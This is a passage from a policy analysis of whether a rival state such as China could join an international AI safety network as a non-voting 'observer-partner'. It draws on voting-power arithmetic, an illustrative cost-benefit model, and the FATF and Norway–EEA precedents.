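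If findings went to **every participant**, the observer-partner would receive the same findings about others that they receive about it. In a body with ten members, nine other governments already see each member's report, so this would add only one reader. But that reader might be China, which could then see some of the sensitive results that an American lab now shows only to the US and British governments. Companies could respond by giving evaluators less access, which would make the findings less useful to everyone.

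The members could lessen that drawback by sharing less detail. Every participant might receive the same short summary for every lab, listing the model's fingerprint, the date, the tests, the pass-or-fail results and any limits on access. The secretariat would hold the rest. An observer-partner would have few grounds to object, as long as the members' labs took the same tests.

Even a short summary of a failed test would reveal to rivals that a model has a dangerous ability. The secretariat could delay reporting the failure until the lab had added safeguards or cancelled the release. But if the model was already in use, other governments would need the warning immediately.

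## What withholding the vote changes

An observer-partner could receive the same test results as every other government but have no vote on which tests its labs must take. How much it loses by not having a vote depends largely on how the body makes decisions.

### What one vote is worth

Suppose China joined the Network's ten members, each of the 11 had one vote, and a rule needed a simple majority. (The Network has no known voting rule, so this is only an illustration.) China's vote would decide the result only if the other ten split five to five. If each of the ten is equally likely to vote yes or no, and they decide independently, the chance of that is:

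C(10,5) / 2^10 = 252 / 1,024 ≈ 25%

Here C(10,5) is the number of ways to pick the five members who vote yes, and 2^10 is the number of ways all ten can vote. In a body of 39, the other 38 would have to split evenly, and the chance falls to about 13%. Political scientists call this chance the Penrose-Banzhaf measure of voting power.

Unlike coin tosses, governments' votes depend on leanings and alliances, which affect how often an eleventh member's vote would decide the outcome. If each of the other ten independently has an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, they will split evenly, and so let the eleventh decide, less than 3% of the time. The eleventh vote never changes the outcome if six of the ten always vote together, but it always does if two blocs of five oppose each other on everything. A large state without a vote can still change other governments' votes by offering them trade or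 threatening to withhold it.

A majority vote also does little to help a newcomer block a rule. In a body of ten governments, a rule needs six votes to pass, and it still needs six after an 11th joins. A no from the newcomer therefore has no effect, because supporters need six of the original ten either way. The newcomer's vote helps only when it wants a rule to pass and exactly five of the others vote yes.

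Under consensus, by contrast, any member can block a decision. In practice, officials negotiate until almost everyone agrees, and a single holdout can then stop the decision or demand changes to the wording. The coin-tossing model is misleading here because it implies that the other ten members would all agree only once in 1,024 decisions, so the newcomer would hardly ever be the only one objecting. Withholding the vote therefore disadvantages a state most in a consensus body, which is also where the members have most reason to withhold it.

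### The state's choice

A government deciding whether to take the seat has more to consider than the vote. In simplified form, it should join if:

A + S + M − D − pL > O

- A is the value of access to papers, training and incident warnings.
- S is the value of the standing that comes with a seat.
- M is the value of any market or chip benefits that members attach to it.
- D is the cost of disclosure, including what rivals learn.
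- p is the chance that members adopt a harmful rule the state cannot block, and L is what that rule would cost it.
- O is the value of its best alternative, whether that is staying out or joining another body.

Suppose, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, that A is 20, S 10, M 40, D 35, p 30%, L 50 and O 10. The expected loss from unwanted rules, pL, is then 15, and the seat is worth 20 + 10 + 40 − 35 − 15 = 20. This is more than O, so the state joins. A veto would cut p to zero and raise the seat's value to 35, but the state would join without one.

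| Invented case | Seat without a vote | Seat with a veto | Best alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 20 | 35 | 10 | Joins either way |
| No market or chip benefits (M = 0) | −20 | −5 | 10 | Stays out either way |
| More secrets to protect (D = 55) | 0 | 15 | 10 | Joins only with a veto |
| A better offer elsewhere (O = 25) | 20 | 35 | 25 | Joins only with a veto |

The market and chip benefits make the biggest difference in this example. Without a vote, the state joins only if M is above 30. The veto is worth 15, so it changes the state's decision only when the value of the alternative exceeds that of a non-voting seat by less than 15.

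A right to leave can partly substitute for a vote. Suppose the state could quit before a bad rule had done most of its damage, so that L fell from 50 to 20. Then pL would be 6 and the seat would be worth 29, more than the better offer elsewhere, even without a vote.

Nobody can measure these values precisely, and they affect different parts of a government. A trade ministry may gain from the chips while the armed forces worry about the secrets. A government may also refuse to accept even a small chance of a rule that would expose a military programme, and multiplying that chance by the harm would then understate its objection.

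Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed using access to advanced chips as the main inducement. An international agency would certify how each country regulated frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the chips. Belfield assumed that frontier AI would keep needing huge amounts of computing power, and acknowledged that the proposals would be much less compelling if it did not.

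The UAE's acceptance of American conditions on its chips suggests that this inducement can work, at least for a country that depends on imports. China is a harder case because it would gain from more chips but already has enough to refuse an offer it dislikes. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The United States would also have to be willing to sell more chips to China.

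### China and India at the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members decide by consensus, according to the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019). China and India attended as observers before they became members, so for a time each had duties but could not block decisions.

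China became a FATF observer in January 2005, after promising to carry out all 49 of FATF's recommendations, let outside experts evaluate how well it did so, and take an active part in FATF's work (FATF 2005). It would become eligible for membership once it passed an evaluation.

In 2007, evaluators found China fully compliant with only eight recommendations, largely or partially compliant with 32 and non-compliant with nine, according to Civic Research Institute's *FATF Mutual Evaluation of China Finds Rapid Progress, But Significant Deficiencies* (2007). Britain, evaluated at about the same time, was fully compliant with 24. China had no available information on who really owned or controlled companies, which FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of China* (2007) called a major shortcoming.

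FATF admitted China as a full member that June anyway, after about two years and five months as an observer. But China still had to report on its progress at every plenary meeting until October 2008, when the members moved it to annual reports, according to FATF's *Follow-up Report to the Mutual Evaluation Report of China*. They later reduced this to a report every two years. By October 2019 a Chinese official, Xiangmin Liu, was chairing FATF's meetings as its president, according to the Eurasian Group's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 16-18 October 2019* (2019).

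India became an FATF observer on 27 November 2006 and a member in June 2010, according to FATF (2010). Evaluators visited in November and December 2009. India was only partially compliant with nine recommendations required for membership, so the members admitted it on the basis of a detailed action plan and told it to report to every plenary.

India amended its money-laundering and terrorist-financing laws in December 2012. Money-laundering prosecutions rose from six at the end of 2009 to 49 by April 2013, although all 49 were still at trial. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of India* (2013), the eighth follow-up report, recommended ending the regular follow-up based on a review of documents, without a visit. A full evaluation in 2024 was more reassuring and found that India's system was "achieving good results", according to FATF.

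So two large states accepted serious duties before they had a vote, and kept making progress after they got one. The prospect of membership was probably part of the reason, but there were others. Unlike an AI body, FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls and urges banks to scrutinise transactions with some of them, so a government that wants its banks to do business abroad has reason to cooperate whether or not it has a vote.

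Any observer-partner agreement would have to settle whether the promise covers future rules. FATF explains that, under its later admission procedure, a candidate's minister must commit in writing to the recommendations and to the evaluation method "as amended from time to time". FATF's president and other senior delegates then visit the country to check the commitment and judge whether it could pass an evaluation within three years. The members decide whether to invite it as an observer only after that visit. A candidate therefore accepts rules it cannot yet vote on, but it can expect to gain a vote eventually, which an observer-partner might not.

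### Norway and the rules it does not vote on

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have had a permanent version of this arrangement for more than 30 years. They are not EU members, but they take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement, which took effect in January 1994. They help prepare EU rules and later adopt them, but have no vote when the EU decides on them.

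The three states still have several ways to be heard. Norway sends experts to the European Commission and takes part in 32 of the EU's 48 agencies, where much of the technical work happens. All three also comment on proposals, and in June 2026 they gave their views on a planned law on postal deliveries and on the EU's civil protection scheme, according to the Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June*.

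After the EU adopts a law that affects the single market, a joint committee of the EU and the three states decides whether to add it to the agreement. The three states cannot stop the EU from adopting the law, but it does not bind them under the agreement until they consent. This gives them more protection than an observer-partner would have if it promised to follow whatever the members adopted.

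#### What it costs

A Norwegian commission concluded in 2012 that Norway follows EU rules as if it were a member but takes no part when politicians debate and vote on them, according to Civita's *Hvorfor bor Norge soke medlemskap i EU* (2024), a think tank's case for joining the EU. A second committee reviewed Norway's agreement with the EU in 2024. Its summary, the Norwegian Government's *The Committee's main findings, assessments and recommendations*, agreed with the 2012 report that Norway had "a surplus in benefits, but a deficit in co-determination".

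The committee thought Norway's lack of influence was a growing democratic problem because EU rules now reach further into national life. Guri Rosén, the political scientist who led its secretariat, told the University of Oslo (2024) that Norwegians' lack of influence over such laws was a persistent problem.

There are practical problems too. Some officials told the committee that they faced a "legislative tsunami". The government held that it could not assess whether a proposal was relevant to the agreement until the EU had adopted it, which the committee considered too late. The Commission also invites the three states to expert meetings on how to carry out new laws, but these often take place before Norwegian officials have worked out what difficulties a law will cause at home.

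A formal right to refuse a law is worth less when the other side controls a market you need. If the three states refuse an EU law, the EU can suspend the part of the agreement that the law affects. They can also delay. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) reported that 595 EU laws and other acts were waiting to enter the agreement on 8 April 2026. Norwegian ministers have noticed that the EU increasingly links this backlog to other things Norway wants.

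#### Why it lasts

The European market is the main reason. According to Civita, Europe took 72.2% of Norway's mainland exports, which exclude oil and gas, in 2022. EU countries bought 405 billion kroner's worth. The rules also bind EU governments in the same way, so Norwegian companies and workers gain rights abroad in return for the duties they accept at home.

The agreement is also popular in Norway. More than three-quarters of parliament approved it in 1992, parties that support it have won a clear majority at every election since, and polls show steady public support. It lets politicians avoid another bitter argument about joining the EU.

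The committee was not asked to compare the agreement with alternatives, so its report does not show whether Norway would do better with a vote. According to the report, there have been few conflicts because Norway and the EU mostly want similar things. The committee found that Norway has the most influence where its interests match those of EU states and none of those states has a significant conflicting interest. This is discouraging for an observer-partner that is also a rival, because it would have the least influence on the rules it most wanted to change.

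#### The AI Act

The three states' position under the EU AI Act is less certain. The EU labelled the Act as relevant to the EEA, but the Act becomes part of the EEA Agreement only when the joint committee adds it, and no public record of that decision has been found. Norwegian companies already have to follow the Act for AI they sell in the EU, so adding it to the agreement would extend it to AI they sell only at home.

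The two sides would also have to settle who enforces the Act against a Norwegian developer of a general-purpose model, as the European Commission does in the EU. Where an EU agency can make binding decisions, the Norwegian committee preferred that the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which the three states run themselves, make those decisions for companies in their territory. An AI body could similarly let an observer-partner's own inspectorate apply the members' standards under outside review. But Norway is not known to have a frontier lab, so accepting the Act would be a much smaller concession for it than for China.

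### Who wants the vote withheld, and who objects

Members that would withhold the vote fear that a government will use it to protect its own labs. Under consensus, one state could block a disclosure rule or insist on wording so vague that every lab would comply. Members therefore have good reason to deny a rival a veto, but they could still give it an ordinary vote if they adopted standards by majority. Under a two-thirds rule in a body of 11, the newcomer would cast the deciding vote about 12% of the time, assuming as before that each member votes by coin toss.

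However, every existing member would also lose its veto. A government that wants to protect its own companies might prefer to keep its veto and deny the newcomer a vote, which would protect the members' labs as well as the standard.

A consensus body can sometimes act against one of its own members, though. In February 2023, FATF suspended Russia's membership over the war in Ukraine (Politicsweb, *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023*, 2023). But members would find it much harder to justify suspending a state just for objecting to a draft.

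#### The demand for equal participation

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), reports that China describes its approach to AI governance in terms of openness, equality, respect for sovereignty and development. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South, KBC reported. China could object on these grounds that a seat without a vote would put its labs under rules written by their competitors' governments. The objection is especially strong if the members' own labs do not have to follow the same rules.

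Poorer countries have similar complaints about other bodies. Transparency International's *The FATF process and low and middle income countries* notes criticism that these countries have little influence over the rules on money laundering, even though the rules apply to them.

China might accept a temporary seat without a vote in an AI safety body, but it would probably refuse a permanent one. A common argument for non-voting seats is that a state can influence a rule without voting on it, and that China once accepted such a seat at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). But China entered FATF with a written route to membership, and it has much more to bargain with in AI.

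Other governments may care less about voting. Tanner and colleagues report that in submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A state that mainly wants training and equipment could prefer a seat that provides them over one with an equal vote.

#### American opposition to global regulation

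The United States objects to the rules themselves. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Its domestic policy is similar. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. At the Global Dialogue, a White House adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

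If the United States will accept only voluntary standards, a compulsory promise from an observer-partner would hold that state's labs to stricter terms than American labs, and China could reasonably call that unfair.

The members could instead limit the standard to things American companies already say they will do, such as publishing a safety framework and hiring an outside auditor. The observer-partner would then have less to fear from future rules and so less need for a vote, but the members would learn less about its labs.

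#### Disclosure as a route to a vote

Others would use the vote as a reward. A state would become a full member after its labs had kept their disclosure promises for, say, three years. That would give the state a reason to keep its promise after the first report, when the novelty has worn off and the drawbacks are clearer.

A government might behave well until it gets the vote, then use its veto to stop further checks. FATF reduced this risk by continuing to review China and India after admitting them. An AI body could also grant the vote in stages, starting with decisions on test methods, and bar every government from voting on findings about its own labs.

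The candidate faces the opposite risk, that members could keep finding reasons to delay its admission. China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004 and is still not a member. Published criteria would help, but if admission requires consensus, a single rival can block even a candidate that meets them all.

### Substitutes for a vote

**Consultation** is the easiest option to offer. The members could send the observer-partner every draft standard at least 60 days before a decision and give its experts places in the drafting group. Norway's experience suggests that consultation works best before governments have made deals with one another. The members can still ignore the advice, and consultation is worth very little if they share a draft only after they have agreed on it.

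If the observer-partner had a right to written reasons, the members could not adopt a rule it objected to until they had explained in writing why they disagreed. This wouldn't give the state any power over the outcome, but it would make it harder to adopt a rule whose only real purpose was to hurt a competitor. The government could also show the explanation to its labs when it asked them to comply. The members might respond with a standard paragraph, so the right should require them to address each objection.

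A **right to leave** limits how much harm a bad rule can do. The EEA Agreement lets a state withdraw on 12 months' notice. An AI body would need a condition on leaving, because a government could otherwise quit just before one of its labs had to report a dangerous result. The duty to disclose could continue for any model the lab started training before the government gave notice.

A more limited version would let the state keep its seat and decline a particular new rule for its own labs, without blocking it for anyone else. The three EEA states similarly must consent before a law binds them. This addresses both sides' main fear, since the members' standard stays intact and the state does not have to accept rules it had no part in making. In return, the members could withhold the benefit attached to that rule and publish a list of what each state had declined. But a state could decline every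 rule that mattered, so the agreement would need a core of duties with no opt-out, which the state would accept before taking the seat.

Finally, a **review on a set date** stops a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent by default. In October 2025, FATF adopted a policy requiring observer organisations to report on what they have contributed and whether they still meet the criteria. An AI body could review an observer-partner after two years and then give it a vote, renew the seat or end it. The review should also cover whether the members delivered the papers, training and warnings they had promised, so that the state is not the only party assessed.

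### Whether WAICO and bilateral talks weaken the offer

WAICO can offer a state full membership, which the Network might not. Just before WAICO's launch, Guey and colleagues compared 15 AI governance bodies and agreements. They found that WAICO's proposed design opened membership to any sovereign state, set no test of shared values, and emphasized development. They classed the Network as screening its members by values. WAICO is therefore more welcoming to a government that dislikes such tests.

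But a state can belong to both WAICO and the Network, as Kenya does, so the right comparison is usually between WAICO alone and WAICO plus the observer-partner's seat. Suppose WAICO is worth 25 in the invented units, the seat is worth 20, and the overlap in training and standing reduces their combined value by 8. A state that had to choose one would choose WAICO, but a state that can have both will take both, because together they are worth 37.

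WAICO also can't yet provide everything the other seat could. Guey and colleagues gave its proposed design one point out of five for how much of its machinery was in place. WAICO has since gained a founding agreement, but it is still being set up and has no known transparency standard, so it can't yet do much to help a state that wants foreign governments to trust its labs' test results.

States can get some of the same benefits elsewhere. All 193 UN members could attend the Global Dialogue. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, but the UN has authorised none after that. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models, according to Tanner and colleagues. If that succeeds, Chinese labs could compare test methods with foreign experts without their government promising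 any disclosure.

For China, the bilateral dialogue with the United States may weaken the offer more than WAICO does. The dialogue lets China talk directly, and as an equal, with the government whose labs it worries about most, and there is no public sign that Chinese labs have to disclose anything in return. A non-voting seat among ten members, several of them American allies, could look like a step down.

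The dialogue helps other countries much less. Britain, Japan and the other members of the Network have no right to hear what China tells Washington, and the UAE gains nothing from a channel between two other countries. These members may therefore have more reason than the United States to offer China good terms, including an incident-warning arrangement that covers all of them. It is unclear whether they could do so without American agreement, especially if the Network works by consensus.
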